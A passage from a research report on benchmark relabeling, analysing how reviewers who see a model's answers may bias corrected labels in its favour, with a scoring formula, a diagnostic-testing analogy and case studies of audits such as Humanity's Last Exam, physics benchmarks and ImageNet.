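| Wrong | Right | 85 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 10 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 5 | Yes | No |

The model scores 77.0%, eight points below its true accuracy, and 230 items go to review.

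If the reviewers make no mistakes, they keep 135 of the disputed labels and correct the other 95. The model is then marked correct on 85 more items and scores 85.5%. That score is half a percentage point too high because no reviewer saw the five shared errors.

Now suppose the reviewers see the model's answers. They accept all 85 right ones, but also 20% of the 145 wrong ones, which gives the model 29 extra points and a score of 88.4%. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers, the model gets 58 extra points and scores 91.3%.

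The last column of the next table shows a second model that is also right 85% of the time but makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Review | Wrong labels left | Score of the model that raised the flags | Score of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Flawless | 5 | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| 20% undercorrection | 34 | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% undercorrection | 63 | 91.3% | 80.0% |

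Every kind of review in the table reduces the number of wrong labels in the benchmark. The original wrong labels lowered both models' scores, but every wrong label left after review matches the first model's answer, so that model is marked correct on those items. In the 20% case, the second model ends up six points behind, although the two models are equally good and started with the same score.

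Undercorrection rates of 20% and 40% are not extreme. In *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 experiment on judging tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5% of the time. Both figures include mistakes people would have made anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made mistakes significantly less often. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 items where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Specialists with plenty of time might do much better.

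Reviewers who can't see the model's answer also make mistakes, but these don't all favour the model. If they solve the 230 flagged items blind, get 90% right, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, the dataset ends up with 28 wrong labels, not many fewer than the 34 in the 20% case. About five of their mistakes match a wrong answer from the model, which is then scored as correct, and eight or nine cause a correct answer from the model to be scored as wrong. The model's measured accuracy is 85.1%, almost exactly its true accuracy.

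The second model would score only 82.8% on those blind-reviewed labels. The reviewers' new mistakes all fall on items the first model had disputed. The first model had already got most of those items wrong, so the mistakes lower its score only a little, while the second model loses a point for nearly every one. Choosing which items to review by one model's disputes therefore gives that model an advantage even without anchoring.

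### The general formula

The example follows a simple rule:

score after review = a + s + u × d

- a is the model's true accuracy (85%).
- s is the share of items on which the model and the reference label give the same wrong answer, which nobody reviews (0.5%).
- u is the undercorrection rate.
- d is the share of items that are disputed and on which the model is wrong (14.5%).

Since d = 1 − a − s, the formula can also be written as

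score after review = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − a − s)

This form of undercorrection hides the same fraction of the model's disputed mistakes however accurate the model is. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time and reviewers accepted 40% of its wrong answers, it would score 97.1%. Its score would be only about two points too high, but its error rate would appear to be 2.9% instead of 5%.

The formula assumes that each item has one right answer, that people review every flagged item, and that they never reject the model's right answers. If they reject a share o of those answers, the score falls by o times the share of items where the model is right and the label is wrong. In the example, rejecting 10% of the right answers would lower the score by 0.85 points, less than a third of the 2.9 points gained from 20% undercorrection. Anchoring also makes reviewers less likely to reject right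 answers.

The formula also assumes that reviewers relabel faulty items and keep them. Some teams delete them instead, but this doesn't remove the bias. If flawless reviewers deleted the 95 flagged items with wrong labels, the model would score 770 out of 905, or 85.1%. If anchoring led reviewers to also delete 27 (20%) of the 135 flagged items with correct labels, it would score 87.7%.

The assumption that mistakes are spread evenly is the most likely to fail, since both people and models find some items harder than others. Suppose the model gets 45 of the 100 mislabeled items wrong, and on 30 of them gives the same wrong answer as the label. Reviewers never check those 30, because the model doesn't dispute them. If the model's overall accuracy is still 85%, it scores 88.0% after flawless review, three points too high, and nothing in the reviewers' work would reveal the error.

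Models and labels probably often share the same error on questions with only two options, because a model that gets a mislabeled item wrong can only give the same answer as the label. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the test labels to be wrong, and three other models each disagreed with 73% to 83% of those labels. Reviewers who checked only the items that one of these three models disputed would therefore have missed 17% to 27% of the labels Gemini judged wrong.

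Even accurate flags can leave many errors unreviewed, because there are so many unflagged items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items that stronger models tended to miss more often than weaker ones. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. There were about 18,000 unflagged items, so that 3% amounts to roughly 550 questionable items, against about 700 among the flagged ones.

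In the example, the model that finds the errors affects reviewers' mistakes only through u. Researchers who compare error-detection tools often assume it has no effect at all. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reasons that if relabeling errors don't depend on the detection method, they affect all methods in proportion and don't change their ranking. That assumption may be fair when reviewers see only the item. But if they also see the detecting model's answer, their errors depend on which model it was, and a tool whose wrong answers are persuasive will lead to worse labels than expected from its detection score.

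### The same mistake in medical testing

Medical researchers faced this problem when they evaluated new diagnostic tests. In a method called discrepant resolution, they compared a new test with an older, imperfect one and used a third test only on patients for whom the first two disagreed. They then corrected the older test's results and measured the new test's accuracy against the corrected results.

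The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfectly reliable third test settles the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right in eight. Correcting the older test's results in those eight cases raises the agreement to 99.5%.

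But both tests were wrong for seven of the patients on whom they agreed. The new test was actually right for 96.4% of patients, and six of the seven shared errors were sick patients whom both tests missed. Based on the corrected results, the new test would appear to detect 98% of sick patients, but it really detects 86%.

The FDA also points out that correcting only the disagreements can never lower the apparent agreement, and that even a coin flip will improve it. In the 1,000-item example, suppose a coin flip settles each of the 230 disputes between the reference label and the model's label. If the coin picks the model's label half the time, the model scores 88.5%, about the same as when reviewers accept 20% of its wrong answers. But the benchmark then has about 125 wrong labels, more than it started with. So a higher score after relabeling is not evidence that the reviewers did a good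 job.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a diagnostic test's accuracy by retesting only the samples on which two tests disagree, even if the third test is perfect. It says that at least some of the agreements need checking too. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against retesting only the disagreements. Meier suggested in 1998 that researchers also retest a random sample of the agreements, and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to estimate a test's accuracy from the results. The equivalent in relabeling is to add control items to the review batch, chosen at random from those the model doesn't dispute.

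### How often is a flag right?

The share of flags that point to real label errors depends heavily on both the benchmark and the model. In the example, 95 of the 230 flagged labels (41%) are wrong. If the benchmark had ten wrong labels, the same model would flag about 158 labels, and only 6% of those would be wrong. If the benchmark had 100 wrong labels but the model were right 95% of the time, 69% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

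In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) found that most of the labels they had flagged as suspicious were correct. Their dataset is for testing whether small, low-power devices can tell if there is a person in a photograph. They flagged labels with the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues had used, then inspected each flagged label. Only 81 of the 632 flagged labels in the validation set (12.8%) and 267 of the 1,672 in the test set (16.0%) were wrong. They concluded that they needed human checkers, and later had crowdworkers relabel all the images in both sets.

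A disputed label is much more likely to be wrong when many models disagree with it. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the labels of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with those of people who had annotated every image from scratch.

| ImageNet images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% |
| Images that one older classifier, a ResNet-50, gets wrong | 28% |
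| Images that all 66 supervised classifiers get wrong | 61% |

The last row covers the 1,833 images left after Guo set aside those on which the annotators were unsure. In another relabeling of ImageNet, the figure was 69%. Of the same images, 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier might have named another object in the image. A reviewer could defend either the reference label or the model's answer on such an image, and seeing the model's answer first may well determine which one they choose.

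When a label is wrong, the model's answer can be wrong too, as happened with ten of the flagged items in the example. Guo found that for 71% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers, at least one classifier had named something in the picture. For the other 29%, every classifier's answer was wrong, so a reviewer who accepted one would have given the image a wrong label.

The measured accuracy of flags also depends on who judges them. The 81% in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* is based on GPT-5.4's judgments, which it made after weighing assessments from several strong models. The flags also came from models' answers, so some of the apparent success may be models agreeing with one another. In HH-RLHF, Gemini found faults in 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones.

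*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* is more cautious about disputed items. It reports on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, all the answers that the software could read from three models agreed with each other but not with the reference label. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues call these items only "candidates" until people have reviewed them, since two models that are both wrong usually choose the same wrong option. The count is also sensitive to software errors. An earlier version of their software mistakenly copied reference labels into the models' answers and found only 12 such items.

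### What reviewers learn from the queue

A reviewer who works through a queue soon gets a sense of how often the flags are right, and it is reasonable to use that when judging each item. Suppose the evidence in an item doubles the odds that its label is wrong. In a queue like Wake Vision's test set, where 16% of flags are right, the probability that the label is wrong rises to only 28%, so the best guess is that it is correct. The same evidence raises the probability to 76% in a queue where 61% of flags are right, as with the images that all 66 classifiers missed, so the best guess there is that the label is wrong.

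If flags are usually right, it makes sense for a reviewer to side with the model on a single doubtful item. But reviewers who do this across a whole queue will reject the reference label on nearly every doubtful item, including those where the model was mistaken. Their verdicts then partly repeat what they already believed about the flags, so using those verdicts to estimate how often the flags are right is circular.

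Experiments show a similar shift when people search for targets. In a laboratory study described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labelers missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of its experiments, the false alarm rate was above 50% when targets made up 90% of the items, and asking more people didn't reduce it, because most of them made the same mistake.

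When a queue contains many wrong reference labels, reviewers would probably reject more of the correct ones too (false alarms), even without seeing the model's answer. If they do see it, they also have a ready replacement for the label they reject.

Better models may also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort or stay attentive as AI improves. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and randomly varied the quality of the AI predictions they received. According to the abstract posted by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, spent less time on each resume, and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The crowdworkers in Desmond and colleagues' experiment likewise followed a better model's errors more often than a weaker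 one's.

So u in the formula may rise as a improves. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, the final verdicts attributed only 12 of the 250 rejected answers to mistakes by the model. Anyone reviewing such a queue would quickly come to expect the model to be right, which would make the 12 real mistakes harder to spot.

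### Were the models underrated all along?

Model developers can reasonably reply that scores rise after relabeling because wrong labels had been lowering them. This is true in the example, where the original score of 77.0% was eight points too low. After review, the score is 3.4 points too high with 20% undercorrection and 6.3 points too high with 40%, so both corrected scores are closer to the truth than the original. But Hawkins and colleagues note that, for medical tests, either the original or the corrected estimate can be more biased.

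The model's score can be too low before the review and too high after it. In the 20% case, the score rises by 11.4 points, of which 8.5 come from right answers that the old labels had marked wrong and 2.9 come from wrong answers that reviewers accepted. In the 40% case, it rises by 14.3 points, with the same 8.5 from right answers and 5.8 from wrong ones.

To find this split in a real benchmark, someone has to check the reviewers' verdicts independently. In the 20% case, reviewers sided with the model on 114 items, and the model was right on 85 of them, or 75%. The team could give a random sample of these 114 items to experts who have seen neither label. If the experts reach the model's answer on about three-quarters of the sample, about three-quarters of the rise is deserved. The experts will also make mistakes, which on hard questions will probably make the deserved share look smaller than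 it is.

Comparing the model with a second one is an easier but rougher check. Correcting labels that were wrong for reasons unrelated to either model should help two equally good models by similar amounts. In the example, flawless review raises the two scores by 8.5 and 7.6 points. With 40% undercorrection, the model that raised the flags gains 14.3 points and the other gains 3.0. If two models scored similarly before relabeling, and the one whose disputes determined which items were reviewed scores much higher afterwards, the review is the likely cause.

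If the two models' scores stay close together, that is little evidence that the labels are right, because a second model that shares the first one's mistakes would also gain from wrong labels. The check works best when the second model makes different mistakes.

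## Did reviewers see the model's answer when real benchmarks were corrected?

Reviewers saw a model's answer in some of the best-known benchmark corrections and not in others. The table below compares nine reviews, most of them from projects already described. Two projects are new to this report. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) rechecked samples from four datasets that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another.

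| Correction | How the team chose items | What reviewers saw | Who ran it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ten test sets | An algorithm flagged likely errors | The item, its label and the algorithm's guess, in random order | MIT, Cleanlab and Amazon | On average, 51% of the flagged labels proved wrong |
| Zhai and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | All questions | Question, answer and solution; those who made the final decision also saw evidence from models' attempts | Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models | 668 questions kept, 1,143 revised, 689 left as uncertain |
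| Ansari and colleagues, four physics benchmarks | Questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed | Question, reference solution, the model's response and an AI-written review | Yale and Jump Trading, a trading firm | 143 of 250 questions removed |
| Ansari and colleagues, CritPt | 56 of 70, however models had answered | The question; experts worked out the solution, with AI tools allowed | Same | 19 questions repaired, 2 removed |
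| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | The question, then the reference solution, with AI tools allowed | Same | 29 questions repaired, 1 removed |
| Ye and colleagues, MedCalc-Bench | 50 cases where old and recomputed labels differed most | In most cases only the patient note and the question | Stanford | 37 physician answers matched the new label, 10 the old |
| Nahum and colleagues, four text datasets | Every sampled item on which a group of models disputed the label | The item only | Technion and Google | 6% to 21% of sampled labels found wrong |
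| *BioEVAL* | 20 questions that nearly all models failed, mixed with 20 that all models passed | Questions in shuffled order, not marked as failed or passed | The groups that wrote the benchmark | 21 of 40 questions withheld |
| *WhoSaidIt* | Mostly items on which a model disputed the label | The item, with guidelines that a model had helped to draft | Duolingo | Very few gender labels in some languages, a great many in others |

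### Both labels, without their sources

Northcutt and colleagues showed crowdworkers each flagged image beside two possible classes, with example pictures of both. One class was the dataset's label and the other was the algorithm's guess, but the workers didn't know which was which. They therefore couldn't knowingly defer to the algorithm, but its guess still determined which alternative they considered. One ImageNet photograph shows a camel spider, which the dataset labels a tick and the algorithm labeled a scorpion. The workers accepted "scorpion", although a camel spider is neither.

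Experts then reviewed 934 of the flagged ImageNet images on a similar screen. They looked up unfamiliar classes and took 67 seconds per image on average, compared with five for the workers. Both groups found about the same share of labels wrong (41% for the experts, 42% for the workers), but the experts replaced the old label with the algorithm's guess less often, on 17.7% of the images compared with 24.7%. The experts must therefore have rejected at least 28% of the workers' replacements. They also chose "neither" more often, on 10.6% of images compared with 6.4%.

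This looks like anchoring on the suggested label, though having only five seconds and knowing little about arachnids could produce the same result. The experts also saw the algorithm's guesses, so the comparison can't show how many of their replacement labels depended on seeing them.

The algorithm may also have influenced the corrected labels. For ImageNet, its guesses came from a ResNet-50 network. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on 1,428 images whose labels the workers had replaced. Smaller networks tended to do best against the new labels, and one explanation the team offered was that larger networks had learned the dataset's systematic mistakes. Size can't fully explain the rankings, because versions of ResNet-50 from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, ranked 2nd and 28th. Networks trained much like the one that supplied the guesses may have ranked higher because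 they made the same guesses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues first had outside specialists judge whether each question, answer and worked solution was sound. Several models then attempted the question, with eight attempts allowed, and software compared their answers with the reference label. Alibaba's in-house experts considered both the specialists' judgements and the models' results before deciding. If a question was faulty but fixable, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs, models could propose more, and the in-house experts chose among them or combined them.

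The team had rules against deferring to the models. Agreement among models didn't count as proof that an answer was right, and an item stayed in the benchmark only if there was positive evidence that it was sound. But the people who made the final decisions could see the models' results, and nobody made the same decisions without seeing them. The models' repair proposals weren't independent either, because the repair prompt included the existing answer, the existing solution and earlier models' responses.

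The revised labels don't seem to have unduly favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It gained 8.2 points, the fifth-largest gain among the seven models with published results, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 and GPT-5.2 gained 10.0. Models still failed about half of the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so the experts weren't copying model answers wholesale.

On the other hand, every model scored higher on the revised questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the revised questions and 43% overall, and Grok 4.1 scored 43% and 29%. Before the revision, the models had scored by far their lowest on these questions. Perhaps errors are easier to find and fix in questions that are not too hard, since experts and models can both solve them. Or perhaps some of the new answers were biased towards the models' answers. A comparison group of reviewers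 who had not seen the models' answers could have distinguished these explanations.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the corrections. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because calibration improves whenever reference labels move towards answers that models give confidently, whether or not those answers are right. Models also became more confident after experts repaired a faulty question. This finding is more useful because it doesn't depend on the reference label, and it shows that the question became clearer, at least to a model.

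Other teams have examined overlapping parts of the exam. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for science, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. It used an AI agent to search the literature for evidence against the answers, so anyone who checked the agent's findings was reading a case against the reference label. Ansari and colleagues rejected 86 of 202 physics questions. Researchers could compare the teams' verdicts on the questions they share. If teams that saw different models' answers reached the same new answer, that would be fairly good evidence for it, though models often share mistakes.

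### The physics audit

In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers saw more material than in any other correction in the table. The doctoral students had the question, the reference solution, GPT-5.6-Sol's response and an AI-written preliminary review. They reviewed 250 questions that the model had failed and attributed only 12 of the failures to the model.

When two students reviewed the same question, they gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If each student had used the three verdicts in the proportions of the final results (57% benchmark error, 38% grader error and 5% model error), they would have agreed on 47% of questions by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.46, which is moderate agreement.

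In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. In the remaining 22, only one student blamed the model. The final count for the whole audit was only 12 model errors, so the third reviewer who settled the disagreements must have cleared the model in at least 10 of those 22 cases.

One of the audit's rules helps explain this. If the question or its reference solution was defective, the verdict had to be benchmark error, even if the model had also made a mistake. That makes sense for cleaning a benchmark, because a defective question isn't a valid test. But it means that 12 is only the number of failures on sound questions, and the model may also have made mistakes on some of the rest.

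If reviewers had leaned towards GPT-5.6-Sol's answers, its score should have risen more than the scores of models whose answers they never saw. The next table gives average accuracy over four attempts before and after the corrections, with the gain in points. The exception is CritPt, where the scores before correction are averages over five attempts, published by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

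| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 (+81.6) | 7.5 → 84.8 (+77.3) | 11.3 → 87.8 (+76.6) |
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 (+63.7) | 39.5 → 87.6 (+48.1) | 46.5 → 89.9 (+43.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3 → 78.7 (+31.4) | 47.0 → 75.7 (+28.6) | 41.0 → 64.9 (+23.9) |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 (+9.1) | 78.3 → 87.8 (+9.6) | 86.5 → 90.9 (+4.4) |
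| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 (+26.2) | 53.5 → 85.2 (+31.7) | 50.5 → 78.1 (+27.6) |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 (+55.2) | 28.6 → 78.2 (+49.7) | 17.7 → 54.6 (+36.9) |

For the first four benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which questions people reviewed. Its average gain on them was 46 points, compared with 41 for Fable 5 and 37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but there are several other explanations, some of which clearly apply.

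PHYBench accounts for most of the gap, and its grader is the likely reason. The benchmark scores a formula by how closely its form matches the reference formula, and Ansari and colleagues counted only a perfect match as correct. GPT-5.6-Sol started 20 points behind Gemini but caught up once a language model judged whether the formulas were equivalent. GPT-5.6-Sol had probably written its answers in forms that the old grader rejected more often. Reviewers attributed 40 of its 56 PHYBench failures to the grader, and anyone who knows some algebra can check those verdicts.

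A stronger model should also gain more from an unbiased correction, because wrong reference labels cause more of its right answers to be marked wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol seems to be the strongest of the three on these questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it and Fable 5 could use tools, while Gemini could not.

The method of correction also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, even if every verdict was right. In the run that chose questions for review, the model solved 104 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam within five attempts, and nobody audited those. Reviewers removed 86 of the other 98 and kept 12, for which they had attributed the model's failure to the grader or to the model itself. The corrected set therefore has 116 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol had already solved 104 of them at least once, so it was bound to score well.

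GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 47.3% before the audit corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202, and its 78.7% afterwards to about 91 out of 116. Its score therefore rose by 31 points even though it had about four fewer correct answers. Fable 5 lost about seven correct answers and Gemini seven and a half, presumably because they had more often matched the reference label on questions that entered the audit after GPT-5.6-Sol failed them. These differences are small, and they are less certain because the models were rerun with a new grader.

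Removing a faulty question instead of correcting its label can also deny a model points it deserved. Ansari and colleagues note that GPT-5.6-Sol had often solved the removed questions correctly. One of them, about the apparent angles between stars, had a reference answer of −√2, but the correct algebra gives 2 − √2, which was the model's answer.

All this makes a large anchoring effect in the comparison between models unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out, because the other two models may share some of GPT-5.6-Sol's mistakes and gain from them too.

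### Experts who worked out the answers themselves

Ansari and colleagues treated CritPt differently, partly because its official solutions are not public, so the experts had to solve the problems themselves. A specialist reviewed each of the 56 problems regardless of how any model had answered, derived a solution, and only then compared the models' responses with it. The experts found 21 faulty problem statements and five model errors.

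The experts' solutions changed the results greatly. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on all 70 problems, using the official solutions. Graded against the experts' solutions to 56 of them, the model scored 82.6% before any problem statements were repaired. Repairing 19 problems and removing two raised this only to 87.5%. The experts' choice of problems can't explain the jump, because even if the model had failed all 14 unreviewed problems, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about double the published figure.

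Most likely, then, many correct answers had been marked wrong because of the official solutions or the official grader. The experts' solutions may instead lean towards the model's answers, though this is less likely than in the other four audits because the experts didn't start with a finished response from GPT-5.6-Sol. But the protocol allowed them to use AI tools, and each problem had only one reviewer. A physicist who asked a chatbot for help with a hard integral may have been given the same mistake that the tested model made. Ansari and colleagues required reviewers to verify everything independently, but they don't report how often reviewers used AI. Because the official solutions are private, outsiders can't compare them with the experts' solutions.

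Anthropic separately hired experts to correct CritPt and reported that they changed 31 problem statements. Its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. The model, questions and grader all differed from those in the Yale audit, so the similar scores are weak evidence about any single answer. But they make it harder to attribute the high scores to one team's reviewers.

GPT-5.6-Sol gained the least of the three models on CMT-Benchmark, where experts had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. But it also started with the highest score, so it had the least room to gain.

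Repairs pose a separate problem, because experts who rewrite a question also decide what it asks. One item in CMT-Benchmark lists four statements about a quantum model of interacting magnets and asks which are true. The reference label was a and c, and GPT-5.6-Sol had answered a and b. The expert added several missing assumptions, one of which limited statement b to the case without a certain magnetic field, making b true. The expert also changed the quantity in statement c, because c was false as written. The new reference label is a, b and c, and the model gave that answer to the new wording.

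Each of these changes is good physics. Without the added condition, though, the original author's view that b is not true in general was also defensible, and the repair made the model's choice the official one. In a CritPt problem, the missing convention changed the energy by a factor of four, and the expert had to choose between two common conventions. Reviewers who have seen a model's answer can easily, and in good faith, make such choices in its favor. A team could guard against this by having someone who has not seen any model's answer write the repair.

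### Corrections that hid the model's answer

The simplest way to keep a model's answer from influencing reviewers is not to use one. MMLU-Redux, a recheck of the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, sampled 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, regardless of how models had answered them. Experts checked the questions, options and answer key, though they could still be anchored on the key, and the paper estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. For the platinum benchmarks, cleaned-up versions of 15 popular test sets, reviewers instead checked the questions that strong models had got wrong, which finds more errors per hour of work.

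Nahum and colleagues combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, on 160 items from each of their four datasets. When the combined answer differed from the reference label, two of the paper's authors judged the item again. They saw these items in shuffled order, without either label. They rated how consistent each item's two texts were on a scale from 0 to 1, then discussed their disagreements.

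| Dataset | Items on which models disputed the label | Items with a wrong label, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Across the four datasets, Nahum and colleagues' experts sided with the models on about 46% of disputed items. In the physics audit, reviewers judged the model not at fault in 95% of the answers marked as failures. This difference should not be attributed to blinding, because Nahum and colleagues used far weaker models than GPT-5.6-Sol, and many of the physics failures were plain grading errors. But the 46% figure does show that their experts were willing to rule against the models, which makes the errors they found more believable.

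Even this blinding was imperfect, because each item had only two possible labels and the reviewers knew that the models and the dataset disagreed on all of them. That knowledge would not reveal the models' answer if disputes went equally in both directions. But only 10.6% of the labels in MNBM were "consistent", so at least 73% of the disputes must have been cases where the dataset had "inconsistent" and the models had "consistent". A reviewer who knew the dataset could have guessed the models' answer most of the time. Mixing in undisputed items would have made the guess much less reliable.

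*BioEVAL* tested 21 models on its multiple-choice questions, then shuffled the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly (three at most) with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Experts from 17 research groups cast 231 votes in total on whether to keep, revise or remove each question. They recommended changing 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest.

The five easy questions are the most informative part of the result because they show that experts will find something to change in a quarter of the questions even when no model has disputed the answer. The 16 is not a count of wrong reference labels, since reviewers often objected to vague wording, such as "least important", or to questions with more than one defensible answer. Failure by every model is still a strong warning sign, because a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance in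 only about one in 800 audits.

The audit also raised the scores. The team withheld all 21 questions and recomputed the results without rerunning the models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90% on the remaining 359 questions. If it had missed all 16 of the withheld hard questions, its score on the full 380 would have been about 86%. The four-point increase may be justified, but the team audited only 40 questions. The easy questions suggest that many of the 340 unaudited questions could have wording problems too.

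*WhoSaidIt* took a different precaution by having annotators decide what a short text reveals about its writer, such as whether they are a parent or a vegetarian, before considering any model's answer. The team chose about one undisputed item for every two disputed ones, so each annotator had some controls. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed with the annotator, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Labelling first protects the annotator's judgement well, but the senior expert could still be anchored on the model's answer or the annotator's.

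However, a model had influenced the labels earlier. The original instructions were vague, so the team had GPT-4o look through examples and suggest patterns, which experts edited into detailed guidelines. The annotators followed these guidelines, and the models tested on the finished dataset received them in their prompts. This makes the evaluation somewhat circular, because a model helped define the categories that models then had to recognize. Without the guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score on the label "meat-eater" fell from 83 to 24.

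That fall doesn't prove that the labels favour models, because the label has odd rules, such as counting people who eat eggs as meat-eaters, and people would probably also do badly without the instructions. Still, hiding a model's label from annotators can't remove an influence that reached them through the guidelines. The guidelines changed a great deal in some languages. Kappa between the old and new gender labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A Chinese-speaking annotator using the old guidelines would have produced a very different dataset.

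### Seven out of seven

The MedCalc-Bench audit is the only correction here in which physicians judged some cases with an AI's argument in view and others mostly without it. In the first part, a physician read seven of an AI auditor's critiques of the original labels, along with the patient notes, and agreed with all seven. In the later part, three physicians computed 50 disputed scores themselves. Their answers matched the AI's recomputed label on 37 (74%), the original label on 10 (20%), and neither on at least three.

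The 100% and 74% figures measure different things, so the difference between them can't simply be attributed to anchoring. The physician who read the critiques judged only whether the original label had a problem, and did not have to endorse a particular replacement. The comparable figure from the later part is 80%, the share of cases (40 of 50) in which a physician's own answer differed from the original label. If unanchored physicians agree with such critiques 80% of the time, they will still agree with seven out of seven about one time in five.

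The cases also differed. The physician picked the seven from his own specialty, and the AI had flagged all of them as likely errors, so he may have been right to agree every time. The 50 cases were among those where the old and new labels disagreed most. Ye and colleagues write that the physicians worked from first principles "in most of these", so some of the 50 reviews may not have been fully blind. All three physicians were co-authors of the paper, and one was the physician who had read the critiques.

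The blind part is far more useful as evidence about the new labels. About a quarter of them differed from a physician's answer, which the seven agreements could not have shown. Some of those differences aren't errors by the AI, because many notes follow a patient over weeks without specifying which day to score, and the official guideline's rules for converting doses of the opioid methadone changed between editions. When a physician's answer revealed a systematic mistake in how the AI computed one score, the team also corrected that score in notes no physician had reviewed.

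### Two relabelings of ImageNet

Two projects have relabeled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For ReaL, which Beyer and colleagues published in 2020, models proposed classes for each image and human raters judged whether each one was present. For ReImageNet, which Guo used to study images that every classifier gets wrong, people annotated the images from scratch. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, and according to ReImageNet, 11.1% are. The two agree on 86% of images.

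ReaL and ReImageNet agree on 86% of images about whether the original label is wrong, but they reject surprisingly few of the same labels. Both reject the label on about 6.4% of images, ReaL alone on 9.3%, and ReImageNet alone on 4.7%. Two relabelings that rejected labels independently at the same overall rates would agree on 77% of images, so kappa is only about 0.40. Each project rejected thousands of labels that the other accepted.

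Anchoring probably doesn't directly explain why ReaL finds more wrong labels. An image can have several correct labels in ReaL, so raters who accept a model's proposal too readily add a label without removing the original one. If the original class was among the proposals, as it usually would be with models trained on ImageNet, these raters would also be more likely to keep it. ReaL also accepted the original label without human review when all the models agreed with it. Both features should make ReaL find fewer wrong labels.

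The rules for counting images that nobody can label seem a better explanation. ReaL's 15.7% includes 3,163 images, or 6.3% of the set, that ended up with no acceptable label. On another 9.4% of images, its raters accepted some label but not the original. The counting rules can therefore move the total by more than the 4.6 points that separate the two. A rater choosing among proposed classes may also leave an image without a label when none of them fits, whereas an annotator who starts from scratch can look for one that does.

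Anchoring would matter more in the labels that ReaL added. A classifier gets a point for naming any class that the raters accepted, so each wrong class they accepted raises the scores of the models that proposed it. The total number of wrong original labels doesn't measure this effect. A better test would show people the classes that only ReaL accepts, mixed with plausible classes that no model had proposed. If people accepted both kinds about equally often, the models' proposals would have had little influence on the raters. If they rejected many of ReaL's extra labels, some of the accuracy that classifiers gained on ReaL would come from raters accepting wrong labels.

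## Should reviewers see the model's answer, and if so when?

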